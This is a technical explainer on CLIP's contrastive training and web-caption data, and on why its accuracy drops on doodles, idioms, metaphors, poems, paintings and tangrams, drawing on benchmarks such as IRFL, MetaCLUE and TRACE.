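# Why CLIP does worse on images and text unlike its web training data

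## How CLIP learns from web captions and how it is tested on new material

CLIP (short for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a computer vision model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. Given any image and any piece of text, it produces a single score for how well the two match. This score is enough to sort photographs into categories the user chooses, or to search a collection of pictures by typing a description. CLIP works very well on ordinary photographs and plain descriptions, but considerably worse on doodles, poems, metaphors and idioms. There is more than one plausible reason for this difference.

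CLIP's design is still in use. *Clipstral* (2026) describes a model from the company Mistral, trained on a pool of about 7.6 billion image-text pairs with the same loss function as the original. The name CLIP now also covers other models of this design, including OpenCLIP, a family of openly released models trained on public web data.

### Two encoders, one loss

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the text encoder does the same for a text. Both embeddings have the same length, so they can be compared directly. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, tried two kinds of image encoder, a convolutional network (ResNet) and a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Their basic text encoder is a transformer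 with 12 layers and 63 million parameters. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and takes at most 77 of them, though *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) puts the effective length below 20. The two encoders work separately, so an image gets the same embedding whatever text it is compared with.

CLIP compares an image embedding with a text embedding by cosine similarity. It scales both vectors to length one, multiplies them position by position, and adds up the products. The result lies between −1 and 1 and is higher when the vectors point in more similar directions.

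Training proceeds in batches of B image-text pairs; Radford and colleagues used B = 32,768. Within a batch the model has to pick out, for each image, the text that came with it, and for each text, the image that came with it. With s(i, k) for the cosine similarity of image i and text k, the two probabilities that matter and the loss that combines them are

$$p(i)=\frac{\exp(\gamma\,s(i,i))}{\sum_{k=1}^{B}\exp(\gamma\,s(i,k))},\qquad q(i)=\frac{\exp(\gamma\,s(i,i))}{\sum_{k=1}^{B}\exp(\gamma\,s(k,i))},\qquad \text{loss}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{\log p(i)+\log q(i)}{2}$$

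Here p(i) is the probability the model assigns to the right text for image i, out of all the texts in the batch, and q(i) is the probability of the right image for text i. The loss is called symmetric because it weights both directions equally. The factor γ is the inverse of the temperature, and it controls how much a small difference in similarity changes these probabilities. Radford and colleagues started it at about 14 (a temperature of 0.07), let training adjust it, and capped it at 100.

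A batch of three can show how this works. The captions in the table are real samples from the public dataset described in *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022). The similarities are invented, with the wrong pairs set unusually close to the right ones so that their effect on the result is visible. Suppose the colour palette is mostly greens, and γ is 100.

| | "Green Apple Chair" | "sun snow dog" | "Color Palettes" | Probability of the right caption |
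| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image of the chair | **0.30** | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Image of the dog | 0.26 | **0.31** | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Image of the palette | 0.28 | 0.25 | **0.29** | 0.72 |
| Probability of the right image | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.67 | |

For the chair, multiplying by γ gives 30, 27 and 28. The probability of the right caption is 1 / (1 + e⁻³ + e⁻²) = 1 / (1 + 0.050 + 0.135) = 0.84, and its negative logarithm is 0.17. The other two rows contribute 0.02 and 0.33, and the three columns contribute 0.14, 0.02 and 0.41. The loss is the mean of all six, about 0.18. Uniform guessing would give a loss of log 3, or 1.10. These probabilities depend strongly on the temperature. With γ at its starting value of 14, the first row would give the right caption a probability of only 0.42.

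Most of what remains of the loss comes from the palette, whose similarity to the chair's caption is just 0.01 below its similarity to its own. A training step changes the weights of both encoders so that the 0.29 tends to go up and the 0.28 down. So the image encoder comes to represent whatever tells one caption from another. If no caption ever mentions that a snowy scene looks lonely, representing the loneliness gains the model little. (The general name for this gap between what an image contains and what its caption mentions is information imbalance, from Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*.)

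Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned to recognise object categories three times more slowly than a simple baseline that ignored word order. Training the baseline to predict only which text belonged to which image made learning another four times more efficient, so they chose the contrastive loss.

### Classifying and searching without further training

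Once trained, CLIP can do a task "zero-shot", meaning without having seen any examples of that task. *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, gives the example of telling dogs from cats. The model computes how similar an image is to each of two texts, "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the text with the higher similarity is the answer. This is a single row of the table above, with class names in place of captions. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way. It matched the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs on which ResNet-50 was trained.

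Retrieval is the same calculation with a longer list of candidates. One computes the similarity between a text and every image in a collection and sorts the images by score, or starts with an image and sorts texts. Menon, Chandratreya and Vondrick (2022) point out in *Task Bias in Vision-Language Models* that the two directions are symmetric. In both, CLIP can only rank the candidates it is given, so one always comes first even if none fits.

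The wording of the candidate texts affects CLIP's accuracy. Radford and colleagues found that single-word texts were rare in the training data, and that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points over the label alone. Averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5 points. Part of the gain comes from clarifying ambiguous labels ("boxer" is a breed of dog in one of their datasets, but an athlete in many captions). They attribute another part to full phrases being more like the text CLIP was trained on. So even on everyday photographs, accuracy drops when the text differs slightly from the training captions.

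### The training text

OpenAI has not published CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes, but Radford and colleagues describe how they gathered them. They drew up 500,000 search queries, starting with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and adding common word pairs, article titles and entries from the WordNet dictionary. They then collected pairs whose text contained one of the queries, taking at most 20,000 pairs per query to limit the share of common subjects. They report that the text is usually a full sentence that describes the image in some way.

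The datasets built by LAION, a non-profit group, are a public alternative to CLIP's training data, so their captions can be read directly. LAION took every image with an alt-text from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Alt-text is the text a web page supplies for cases where the image does not display. Screen readers read it aloud to blind users, and search engines use it for indexing. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) collected 400 million pairs, and LAION-5B followed with 5.85 billion, 2.32 billion of them in English. A cleaned re-release, Re-LAION-5B, has about 5.5 billion. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), LAION made it after links to suspected child sexual abuse material were discovered in the original.

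Besides the three captions in the table, the LAION-5B paper prints "pink, japan, aesthetic image". All four were top search results, so they are tidier than a random draw would be. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) prints random draws from six sources of web captions. One begins "Wholesale toy candy machine for sale". Another, apparently about missing cufflinks, includes "To link or not to link, that is the question". Web captions like these therefore include some wordplay among a great many shop listings.

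To remove unrelated image-text pairs from the LAION datasets, Schuhmann and colleagues scored the candidates with CLIP, using OpenAI's own model for English text and another group's multilingual version for other languages. For LAION-5B, they dropped English pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28. This filter removed around 90% of some 50 billion images. A line of verse beside a photograph is likely to score low, however apt it is, so the filter probably removed such pairs more often than literal ones. If OpenAI's model is weak on figurative text, that weakness has to some extent carried over into the English part of the public datasets.

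OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M match or nearly match OpenAI's on standard tests, and much of the research on unusual material uses them. This helps because researchers can check claims about what OpenCLIP's training captions contain, while they can only infer what was in OpenAI's.

### Sketches, poems and metaphors

A domain shift is a difference between a model's training data and its test data. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) uses "domain" for a group of images with a common style, such as photographs, paintings or sketches. But CLIP takes both images and text as input, and either can differ from the training data.

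Sometimes the images are unlike CLIP's training data but the text is ordinary. *Rethinking Domain Adaptation and Generalization in the Era of CLIP* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP on DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same 345 kinds of object in six styles, using candidate texts such as "a photo of a [object name]". In one comparison, CLIP correctly named 81.7% of the photographs, 67.8% of the clip art, 58.6% of the sketches and 12.5% of the "quickdraw" images, which are doodles of a few strokes. Guessing would give 0.3%. CLIP also does poorly on handwritten digits. Radford and colleagues report that it got 88% right on a standard set where people reach 99.75% and a simple classifier on the raw pixels also beats CLIP. They searched CLIP's training data and found almost no similar images.

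A test can also pair ordinary photographs with unfamiliar text. *Mining Contextualized Visual Associations from Images for Creativity Understanding* (Sahu, Ananthram and McKeown, 2025) used a dataset of 8,292 Flickr images that English majors had matched with short poems of around seven lines. One poem begins "What is lovely never dies, but passes into other loveliness". The model has to find the photograph that goes with each poem.

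Images and text can also both be unfamiliar. Sahu and colleagues' other dataset pairs 1,540 metaphors, such as "Thought is a vulture", with pictures that the image generator DALL·E 2 made for them. Some pictures convey the metaphor's meaning, while others are literal distractors that show the things it names but not what it means. To explain their results, Sahu and colleagues hypothesize that the poems are a smaller shift from CLIP's training data than the metaphors are, because the photographs are of a familiar kind, but they did not measure either shift.

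The poem test also has less definite answers than the sketch test, a difference unrelated to training data. A sketch of a dog has one right label, but a poem about loveliness would suit many photographs, and the "correct" one is the one a student picked. Sahu and colleagues had people judge captions but not attempt the retrieval, so how well a careful reader would do is unknown. Anyone attempting it may make some of the same errors as CLIP.

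### Scores and what guessing would give

Classification is scored by accuracy, and guessing among K classes gives 1/K. When the model chooses between the right picture and one literal distractor, K = 2, so guessing gives 50%. A result well under 50% on such a test means that the model systematically ranks the literal picture higher.

Retrieval studies mostly report two measures. Recall at k is the share of queries whose correct match is among the k top-ranked candidates. With N candidates and one correct match per query, random guessing gives a recall at k of k/N. Average rank is the mean position of the correct match, and lower is better. Random guessing puts the match at each position from 1 to N equally often, so its average rank is (1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2. With 1,000 candidates, random guessing gives a recall at 10 of 1% and an average rank of 500.5.

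Recall and average rank can give different impressions of the same results. If a model ranks the correct match first for four of five queries over those 1,000 candidates and 996th for the other, its recall at 1 is 80%, but the average rank is 200. OpenCLIP showed a similar pattern with real poems. It ranked the right photograph first for 15% of them and in the top twenty for 50%, but the average rank was 70, so the right photograph must have ranked very low for some of the remaining half.

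Neither measure means much without N, which Sahu and colleagues do not state. If the candidates for each poem were all 8,292 images in the dataset, guessing would give an average rank of about 4,147, far worse than 70. On one of their metaphor tasks, OpenCLIP's average rank was 3,289, which is exactly what guessing would give with 6,577 candidates but would be respectable with 50,000.

Each of these scores depends on the captions CLIP learned from, the mix of images paired with them, and a final comparison that reduces an image and a text to one number. A lower score on a doodle, a poem or a metaphor could come from any of the three.

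## What tests on idioms, metaphors, dreams and abstract shapes show

CLIP's accuracy on metaphors and idioms depends heavily on the wrong answers it is given. When CLIP has to choose which of four pictures conveys a metaphor's meaning, it is right around 70% of the time if the other three are random. If some of the others show things that the metaphor names, it does about as well as guessing. Yosef, Bitton and Shahaf (2023) report both results for the same four CLIP models in *IRFL* (Image Recognition of Figurative Language).

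### Figurative pictures against literal ones

The IRFL dataset pairs figurative phrases with pictures from the web. For idioms, Yosef and colleagues took definitions from online dictionaries and searched Google Images for both the idiom and its definition, because searching for the idiom alone brings up mostly literal pictures rather than pictures of its figurative meaning. They discarded pictures with the relevant words written in them, since a model could choose those by reading. Five crowd workers then labelled each picture as figurative, literal, both at once, partly literal or none of these. A partly literal picture shows some object from the phrase. For "ruffle someone's feathers", a picture of a person causing discomfort is figurative and a picture of a bird is partly literal. At least three workers agreed on 94% of the pictures.

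The dataset covers 628 idioms, 35 metaphors and 142 similes. The similes needed a different kind of distractor. For "The car is as fast as a cheetah", the right picture shows a fast car, and the distractors show a cheetah and a slow car.

Each question in the main test offers four pictures: the right one, one to three partly literal distractors, and enough random pictures to make four. In another version, all the distractors are random. For idioms, the model got the definition along with the phrase. The table gives the percentage of right answers with four candidates, where guessing gives 25%. The table's similes are the "closed" kind, which state the shared property ("as fast as").

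| CLIP model | Idioms, literal distractors | Idioms, random distractors | Metaphors, literal distractors | Metaphors, random distractors | Similes, literal distractors | Similes, random distractors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RN50 | 14 | 60 | 27 | 66 | 47 | 97 |
| ViT-B/32 | 16 | 67 | 23 | 73 | 45 | 97 |
| ViT-L/14 | 17 | 71 | 25 | 72 | 52 | 97 |
| RN50x64 | 22 | 67 | 30 | 76 | 52 | 96 |

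Majority votes among five people were correct on 97% of the idioms, 99.7% of the metaphors and 100% of the similes with the literal distractors present, though one person alone might do a little worse. CLIP's best scores were 22% on idioms and 30% on metaphors. With only 135 idiom questions, 22% is within sampling error of the 25% expected from guessing, but a score of 14% is probably worse than chance.

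Across all the models Yosef and colleagues tested, 92 to 100% of wrong answers were partly literal pictures. If a model erred at random on a question with two literal distractors and one unrelated picture, it would choose a literal one only two thirds of the time. Several models of other designs did no better than CLIP on metaphors, scoring 18 to 23%. One of them, ViLT, processes the image and text together in a single network, so CLIP's separate encoders can't be the whole explanation for the low scores.

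Adding the definition helps, but accuracy stays low. With literal distractors, CLIP scored 5 to 7% when the text gave only the idiom, far below guessing, and the 14 to 22% in the table when it also gave the definition. Even with the meaning spelled out, the models often chose a picture that illustrated only one or two words of the text.

With random distractors, the definition has a much larger effect:

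| CLIP model | Idiom alone | Idiom with definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RN50 | 30 | 60 |
| ViT-B/32 | 38 | 67 |
| RN50x64 | 38 | 67 |
| ViT-L/14 | 46 | 71 |

The second column is weaker evidence of figurative knowledge, because Yosef and colleagues found most of the figurative pictures by searching for the definitions. Matching a definition to its picture is therefore close to ordinary caption matching. The idiom alone is a better test, because a picture labelled figurative shows the idiom's meaning without the objects it names. On that test CLIP scored 30 to 46%, not far above 25%.

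The simile scores overstate CLIP's figurative understanding even more. The sentence about the car and the cheetah names a car, the right picture shows a car, and a random picture almost certainly doesn't, so a model could get nearly all such questions right by matching the named object. "Open" similes, which leave out the shared property ("Her heart is like a stone"), were almost as easy as closed ones with random distractors, at 94 to 96%, but harder with literal distractors, at 35 to 41%. The 94 to 97% on similes is therefore weak evidence that CLIP understands figurative language, and the idiom scores are better evidence.

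The results from the two versions of the test are consistent if a figurative match adds a little to the similarity and a literal match adds a lot. Suppose an idiom has a similarity of 0.18 with a random picture, 0.20 with a figurative one and 0.26 with a partly literal one (invented numbers). CLIP picks the picture with the highest score, so it would choose the figurative picture over any number of random ones, but not over a single partly literal one. Yosef and colleagues also had the models rank mixed sets of figurative and partly literal pictures, and measured what share of the top k were figurative, where k is the number of figurative pictures in the set. For the CLIP models, the share was 36 to 39% with idioms and 22 to 29% with metaphors.

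The size of the literal advantage depends partly on how Yosef and colleagues chose the candidate pictures. Their searches returned far more pictures for each idiom than people could label, so they narrowed them down using ViLT's scores. The likely literal candidates were pictures that ViLT matched strongly to the idiom, and the figurative candidates were those it matched most strongly to the definition. ViLT is also trained to match images with text, so pictures that it scores highly are likely to score highly with CLIP too. The selection therefore makes the literal distractors harder than typical literal pictures, and it favours CLIP when the text includes the definition. People labelled the selected pictures afterwards and could still tell the literal and figurative ones apart.

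*Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Ozaki and colleagues, 2026) supports this with different material. It tested five image generators on similes. Given "a man is eating bread as hard as stone", for example, a generator might wrongly draw a stone. Three annotators with training in linguistics or a related field rated 500 of the images on how clearly the object used for comparison, such as the stone, appeared and how well the image reflected the meaning of the sentence. Images that showed the object more clearly tended to reflect the meaning less well (a correlation of −0.60).

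Wang and colleagues compared these ratings with CLIPScore, a common automatic grade for generated images based on their CLIP similarity to the text. CLIPScore was somewhat higher when the unwanted object was visible (r = 0.38) and was unrelated to how well the image fitted the sentence (r = −0.04). An object detector that only checked whether the object was missing predicted the fit much better (r = 0.51). These images weren't pre-selected using any model's scores, so the literal tendency in IRFL isn't just an effect of using ViLT.

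The same study makes it harder to blame CLIP's text encoder in particular. Dreamlike, the only one of the five generators that relies on CLIP alone to process the text, drew the compared object least often, in 30% of images. Qwen-Image, which uses a large language model instead, drew it most often, in 61%. However, these generators differ in much more than their text encoders.

### Which concept is compared with which

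In IRFL the figurative meaning is in the text, but in advertisements it is often in the picture, for example when a phone is shown as a rocket to suggest that it is fast. *MetaCLUE* (Akula, Driscoll and colleagues, 2022) collected 5,061 advertisements with such visual metaphors. Annotators described each one in the form "___ is as ___ as ___", filling in the advertisement's subject, the shared property and the thing the subject is compared to. In the retrieval test, the model gets an advertisement and 50 of these statements, one of which is right.

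The first version takes the 49 wrong statements from other advertisements. The larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, chose the right statement 76.7% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. Recognising the two concepts in a metaphor, such as a phone and a rocket, would often be enough to do this, because a visual metaphor usually shows or suggests both. Many advertisements also contain text or a logo, which could help CLIP find the match. IRFL excluded most pictures with writing in them, but MetaCLUE didn't.

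Akula and colleagues suspected that CLIP was matching conspicuous objects, so they made the wrong statements more similar to the right one. In one version, the wrong statements differed from the right one only in the first concept, and in another, only in the second. In the last version, the model chose between the right statement and the same statement with its two concepts swapped. The table also shows the results after further training ("fine-tuning") on 70% of the metaphor annotations.

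| Wrong statements | CLIP ViT-L/14 | After fine-tuning | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From other advertisements | 76.7 | 81.8 | 2 |
| First concept replaced | 51.8 | 57.7 | 2 |
| Second concept replaced | 39.9 | 49.1 | 2 |
| Two concepts swapped | 43.1 | 43.8 | 50 |

Some of the drop in the middle rows would be expected from any system, because 50 statements that share most of their words are harder to tell apart than 50 unrelated ones. There is no human score to compare with, and some of the altered statements may be reasonable readings of the advertisement. CLIP still scores 40 to 52%, far above guessing, so it does match both concepts to the image to some extent.

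A different kind of test swaps the concepts, so the two statements contain the same words and differ only in their order. All three CLIP models scored 41 to 43%, and fine-tuning on thousands of examples barely changed that. A model that ignored word order would score about 50%, so something systematically favours the wrong statement.

One possible reason is that CLIP's text encoder gives more weight to the object mentioned first, while its image encoder gives more weight to larger objects. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found both biases. If the rocket takes up more of the advertisement than the phone, a statement that begins with the rocket would score higher. Two of Akula and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. CLIP was better at rejecting statements with the wrong first concept than those with the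 wrong second one, and a CLIP-based system was better at locating the second concept in the image than the first (43.5 against 33.2 on a standard measure of precision). The explanation is still a guess, and nobody seems to have tested it on these advertisements.

Akula and colleagues also had people compare images generated from the metaphor statements. Fine-tuning one of the generators, Stable Diffusion, on real advertisements raised the CLIP similarity of its images from 30.8 to 32.0, but people liked the images slightly less as pictures of the metaphor. As Wang and colleagues found with similes, a higher CLIP score doesn't mean that an image conveys the figurative meaning better.

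### Paintings and tangrams

Paintings are a useful contrast because they don't look like photographs, but the text describing them can be quite literal. Asperti and colleagues tested whether CLIP could match 1,521 paintings and drawings from the National Gallery of Art in Washington with short summaries of each. Depending on the model, CLIP ranked the right match first for 66 to 83% of them and in the top ten for 97 to 99%. Random guessing would rank the right match first less than 0.1% of the time. So CLIP can match text with pictures that look very different from photographs, at least when they are finished works of art with a clear subject.

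The summaries made this easier than it sounds. A chat model wrote them from the museum's descriptions, with instructions to keep the subject, style and period. The summary of a van Gogh self-portrait describes it as a Post-Impressionist portrait by Vincent van Gogh, then mentions his orange hair and blue smock. CLIP could use the artist's name as well as the description, and its training data presumably included many captions with "van Gogh" in them.

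When the text named only the style, as in "an artwork in Baroque style", CLIP did much worse, ranking the right style first for 32 to 46% of the works. Many errors were near misses, such as Impressionism for Post-Impressionism or Baroque for Rococo, and people without training in art history would make some of them too. In one example, CLIP gave a Post-Impressionist painting a similarity of 0.167 with its own style and 0.171 with "Academic". Asperti and colleagues looked at pairs of neighbouring paintings and concluded that a painting's subject affects its embedding more than its style. A figurative picture in IRFL is at a similar disadvantage, because what matters in it isn't an object that a caption would normally name.

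Asperti and colleagues also compared CLIP with human judges who had rated how well 953 AI-generated paintings followed their prompts. CLIP's similarity scores had a correlation of about 0.4 with these ratings, compared with about 0.7 between individual judges. One prompt described two knights fighting on horseback, but the image had only one knight. The judges marked the image down for the missing knight, but CLIP's score did not reflect it. A linear model could also extract almost no information about visible defects, such as extra fingers, from CLIP's embeddings.

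Tangrams are harder, because both the image and the text are unfamiliar. A tangram is a figure made from seven flat pieces, and people often describe one by saying what it resembles. In *TRACE*, Bingham (2026) used recordings of a game in which two players see the same twelve black silhouettes. One player describes a silhouette, and the other has to pick it out. The descriptions are informal, like "spy vs. spy guy walking with a flag". Bingham took the first message from each first-round trial, 991 in all, and ranked the twelve silhouettes by their similarity to each message.

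A small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) ranked the right silhouette first 17.8% of the time, compared with 8.3% by chance. It ranked it in the top five 55.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% by chance. People playing the game were right 77 to 80% of the time. A larger model, ViT-L/14, reached 26.2%, so size helps, but it still scored far below people.

The gap between CLIP and people was smaller in an earlier tangram test. Ji, Kojima and colleagues (2022), in *Abstract Visual Reasoning with Tangram Shapes*, gave CLIP a description and ten silhouettes to choose from. It chose correctly 16.1% of the time on one set of shapes and 17.9% on another, where guessing gives 10%. People chose correctly only 47.7% of the time on the first set. The descriptions averaged just over two words, and the people who wrote them saw each shape on its own, so they couldn't know that "bird", for example, might fit two of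 the ten candidates. The players in Bingham's recordings could see all twelve shapes and were trying to help a partner. That probably explains much of why people scored nearly 80% there and 48% here, although the shapes and participants were also different. CLIP did about equally badly on both tests, so it seems to have gained little from the more helpful descriptions.

Ji and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on about 6,600 example games, which raised its accuracy on the first set from 16.1% to 43.3%, not far below the human score. The two-encoder design can therefore do much of this task, though CLIP doesn't learn to do so from its web captions.

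Bingham also tried simpler changes, such as putting each description into a phrase like "a black tangram silhouette of ...". A similar template ("A photo of a {label}.") raises CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs, but here the phrase lowered the small model's accuracy from 17.8% to 12.4%. Bingham attributes the drop to the shared words making the embeddings of different descriptions more alike. But each trial involves only one description, so that similarity can't by itself explain the drop. More likely, the added words match all twelve silhouettes about equally well, which leaves less of the text embedding to tell them apart. Scoring each silhouette by its best match across four rotations also lowered accuracy, to 15.2%.

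Some similar models do better than CLIP. The two SigLIP models scored 31.9% and 39.5%, while two OpenCLIP models scored about 15%. Like CLIP, SigLIP has two encoders that learn from image-text pairs, but its loss treats each pair separately instead of comparing all the pairs in a batch. SigLIP also has different training data and divides images into smaller patches. Bingham's tests can't show which of these differences matters, but they do show that contrastive pre-training on web data can produce higher accuracy than CLIP's.

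Bingham's main comparison was with a program that searches the web for pictures matching the description. It compares their shapes with the silhouettes using classical image-matching methods, without a learned image model. On the trials where the search returned pictures, this program scored 44.3% and the best SigLIP model 43.0%. Bingham reports 991 such trials, but the confidence interval around 44.3% runs from 37% to 52%, which would fit a sample of about 165. The similar scores are therefore rather weak evidence that the two systems are equally good.

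Bingham also had CLIP compare the same web pictures directly with the silhouettes, with no text involved at that stage, which helps separate the image problem from the text problem. Its accuracy was 9.1%, almost exactly chance, so unusual wording can't be the only difficulty. CLIP's image encoder doesn't place a photograph of a dancer closer to a dancing silhouette than to the other eleven. However, the best SigLIP model also fell to 9.1%, although it did far better when given the description itself. Comparing a photograph with a silhouette may be an especially poor way to use these models, and it probably understates what their image encoders can recognise.

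CLIP's difficulties also partly overlap with people's. When Bingham repeated the test on 1,013 of Ji and colleagues' shapes, CLIP did worse on the shapes that people described in more varied ways. The correlation was weak (−0.14 for the small model and −0.26 for the large one), so most of the variation must have other causes.

### Drawings of dreams

Sahu and colleagues state in their introduction that CLIP's abilities are limited in poetry and in visualising metaphors, citing *Explaining CLIP through Co-Creative Drawings and Interaction* (Guljajeva, Canet Solà and Clarke, 2023). That paper describes Dream Painter, an art installation in which visitors told a machine a dream and a robot arm drew a picture of it. The paper contains no test of poetry or metaphor.

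The drawings came from CLIPdraw, a method that starts with random lines and repeatedly adjusts them to bring the drawing's CLIP embedding closer to the text's. CLIP's only role is to score how close the two are. The installation used only one colour and stopped after 100 steps, or about 15 seconds, because visitors were waiting.

Four researchers sorted the 51 drawings into four groups: clear pictures of the dream, drawings made up of words, drawings that captured only part of the idea, and drawings that didn't match the dream. Guljajeva and colleagues don't report how many drawings fell into each group. They asked 51 participants how well the picture represented their dream, and the average score was 6.7 out of 10, which seems fairly good for 15 seconds of adjusting random lines. The study didn't compare the drawings with those of another system or a human artist, or test literal descriptions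 against figurative ones.

Some of the failures had nothing to do with CLIP. When one visitor talked about being a slave of the "bot", the speech recognition wrote "boat", so the drawing had waves in it. Visitors could speak English, Spanish, Portuguese or French, and Guljajeva and colleagues note that the translation added errors. They say more steps might have improved some of the worst drawings. For "L'amour", the machine drew many copies of the word "Love". They suggest this may be partly because it could draw only black lines, since a black heart means something different from a red one.

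A few of the failures do seem to come from CLIP. The prompt "Robots Killing People" produced a drawing that has the right elements but seems to show people killing robots, a reversal much like the one in the advertisement test with swapped concepts. "Sitting on a mountain bike" produced a figure sitting on a mountain with a bike sticking out of it. Each is a single drawing from a method that starts with random lines, so another run might have come out differently. Both prompts are literal, and the drawings show trouble with relations between objects. Sahu and colleagues' own measurements on poems and metaphors are much better evidence for their statement than the paper they cite.

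## The view that captions are too short and too literal

A photograph of a tree in a courtyard can suggest shelter or remind someone of a childhood home. If its caption is just "a tree in courtyard", CLIP can usually find the right caption by recognising the tree and the courtyard, so it doesn't need to learn either association. After hundreds of millions of such pairs, its embeddings would represent visible things in detail but very little of what they evoke, leaving almost nothing to match with a poem about shelter. Sahu and colleagues explain CLIP's low scores on poems and metaphors along these lines. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) also attributes a bias toward "simple descriptions of salient objects" to short captions.

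This explanation combines the separate claims that captions are short, that they are literal, and that they leave out associations. "Thought is a vulture" is shorter than most web captions but isn't literal. A 500-word inventory of the courtyard might never mention shelter. "A peaceful courtyard with a tree" is short and fairly literal, yet it names a mood. The distinction matters because each problem would need a different fix: longer captions for the first, figurative captions for the second, and captions that name moods for the third.

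### How long web captions are

Web captions are short. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* reports a mean of 10.5 words and a median of 9 for 500,000 samples from Conceptual Captions, a dataset of about 3.3 million web images with their alt-text. *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (2024) reports a mean length of 10.2 for the captions of DataComp-1B, a newer collection of about a billion pairs. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) counts 29.6 billion tokens in the 2.32 billion captions of the English part of LAION-5B, a mean of about 12.8, far below the 77 tokens that CLIP's text encoder accepts.

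Many of these captions also barely distinguish one image from another. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of the English LAION captions occur more than once, and the most common, "Front Cover", occurs about a million times. More than 6% of the entries come from a single domain belonging to Shopify, a company that hosts online shops. In a sample from LAION-400M, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found "Patent Drawing" 10,027 times and "Throw Pillow" 3,246 times. A random batch of 32,768 English LAION pairs would contain about 14 images captioned "Front Cover". The loss would treat each of those captions as wrong for the other 13 images, so the model could learn from them what a front cover looks like, but not how covers differ.

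Shortness alone is a weak explanation. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) compared about 14 million LAION captions with about 15 million captions from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The Flickr captions were nearly twice as long (115 against 60, apparently in characters), but models trained on the LAION alt-text tended to hold up better on unfamiliar images. This shows that longer captions don't help if they contain the wrong kind of information, but not that short captions are better, because the LAION pairs had been filtered and the Flickr pairs hadn't.

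### How literal they are

*Clue* (Alikhani, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) measured how captions relate to their images. Two linguistics students labelled 5,000 random pairs from Conceptual Captions, and a caption could get several labels. About 65% of the captions described what the image shows, like "forest on a sunny day". About 25% gave information on how, when or where someone took the picture. The other labels included "Story", for background that isn't visible ("she is an actress and model"), and "Subjective", for opinions ("pretty garden").

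Alikhani and colleagues also labelled 5,000 captions written by captioning models. Across both sets, 25% of captions counted as Story and 7% as Subjective. Both labels were rarer among the machine-written captions, so their shares among the human-written ones must be somewhat higher. About a third of the captions therefore don't describe the visible scene at all, and a fair number add something to it, but background facts and opinions are very different from metaphors.

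Conceptual Captions is also more literal than raw alt-text. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) note in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* that the dataset's makers kept only 0.2% of the pairs they collected and required each caption to mention at least one object that image-recognition software had found in the picture. LAION's filter had no such rule. The mix of caption types also varies by source. Captions from the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, were mostly Story, while those from the photo agency Getty Images mostly described the picture or how someone took it.

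*Composition and Deformance* (Wu and Smith, 2023) uses a rougher measure. People had rated how easily single words bring an image to mind, on a scale from 100 to 700, and the paper averages these ratings over the words in each text. Captions from CC12M, a larger relative of Conceptual Captions, scored 383 on average, lines of poetry 323, and sentences from news articles 317. By this measure, captions use words that are easier to picture, but poems are no more abstract than news.

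These averages are a poor measure of figurative language, because many metaphors use words that are easy to picture. "Thought is a vulture" gets a high rating for "vulture", whatever the sentence means. Wu and Smith give the example of "mom's eyes are throwing knives at me", which is easier to picture than "mom is angry at me". A caption dataset with a high average could therefore still contain many metaphors, and a low average doesn't mean that it contains any.

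Some abstract captions get past the usual filters. *ICC* (Yanuka, Alper and colleagues, 2024) shows web captions that CLIP matches strongly to their images, such as "want a ring like this!" and "poaching still remains the biggest threat to tigers". Both name an object in the picture, which is probably why they score well. A line of verse that names no object, such as "What is lovely never dies", might not pass. Yanuka and colleagues also had people rate the concreteness of 500 LAION captions, but they chose the captions to cover a wide range, so the ratings don't show what share of the dataset's captions are abstract.

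Stock photographs may supply captions that link a picture to an idea. Agencies sell pictures of rowing crews to illustrate teamwork and open roads to illustrate freedom, and their captions may name the idea as well as the scene. Alikhani and colleagues' labels don't separate these captions from the rest. If such captions are common, CLIP was trained on many conventional pairings of objects and ideas, and the claim that captions leave out associations is too strong. They would still help CLIP less with an unusual pairing, such as thought and a vulture.

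### Why the image encoder favours what captions usually mention

The claim about omission has the most developed theory. Schrodi and colleagues note that the image encoder has no information about which parts of the image the caption mentions. Its embedding has a fixed length, so giving more weight to one feature leaves less for the others. Weight on a feature that the caption doesn't mention lowers the similarity between the image and its caption. So on average, the encoder does best by giving most weight to what captions usually mention and representing the rest at a smaller scale or in fewer dimensions.

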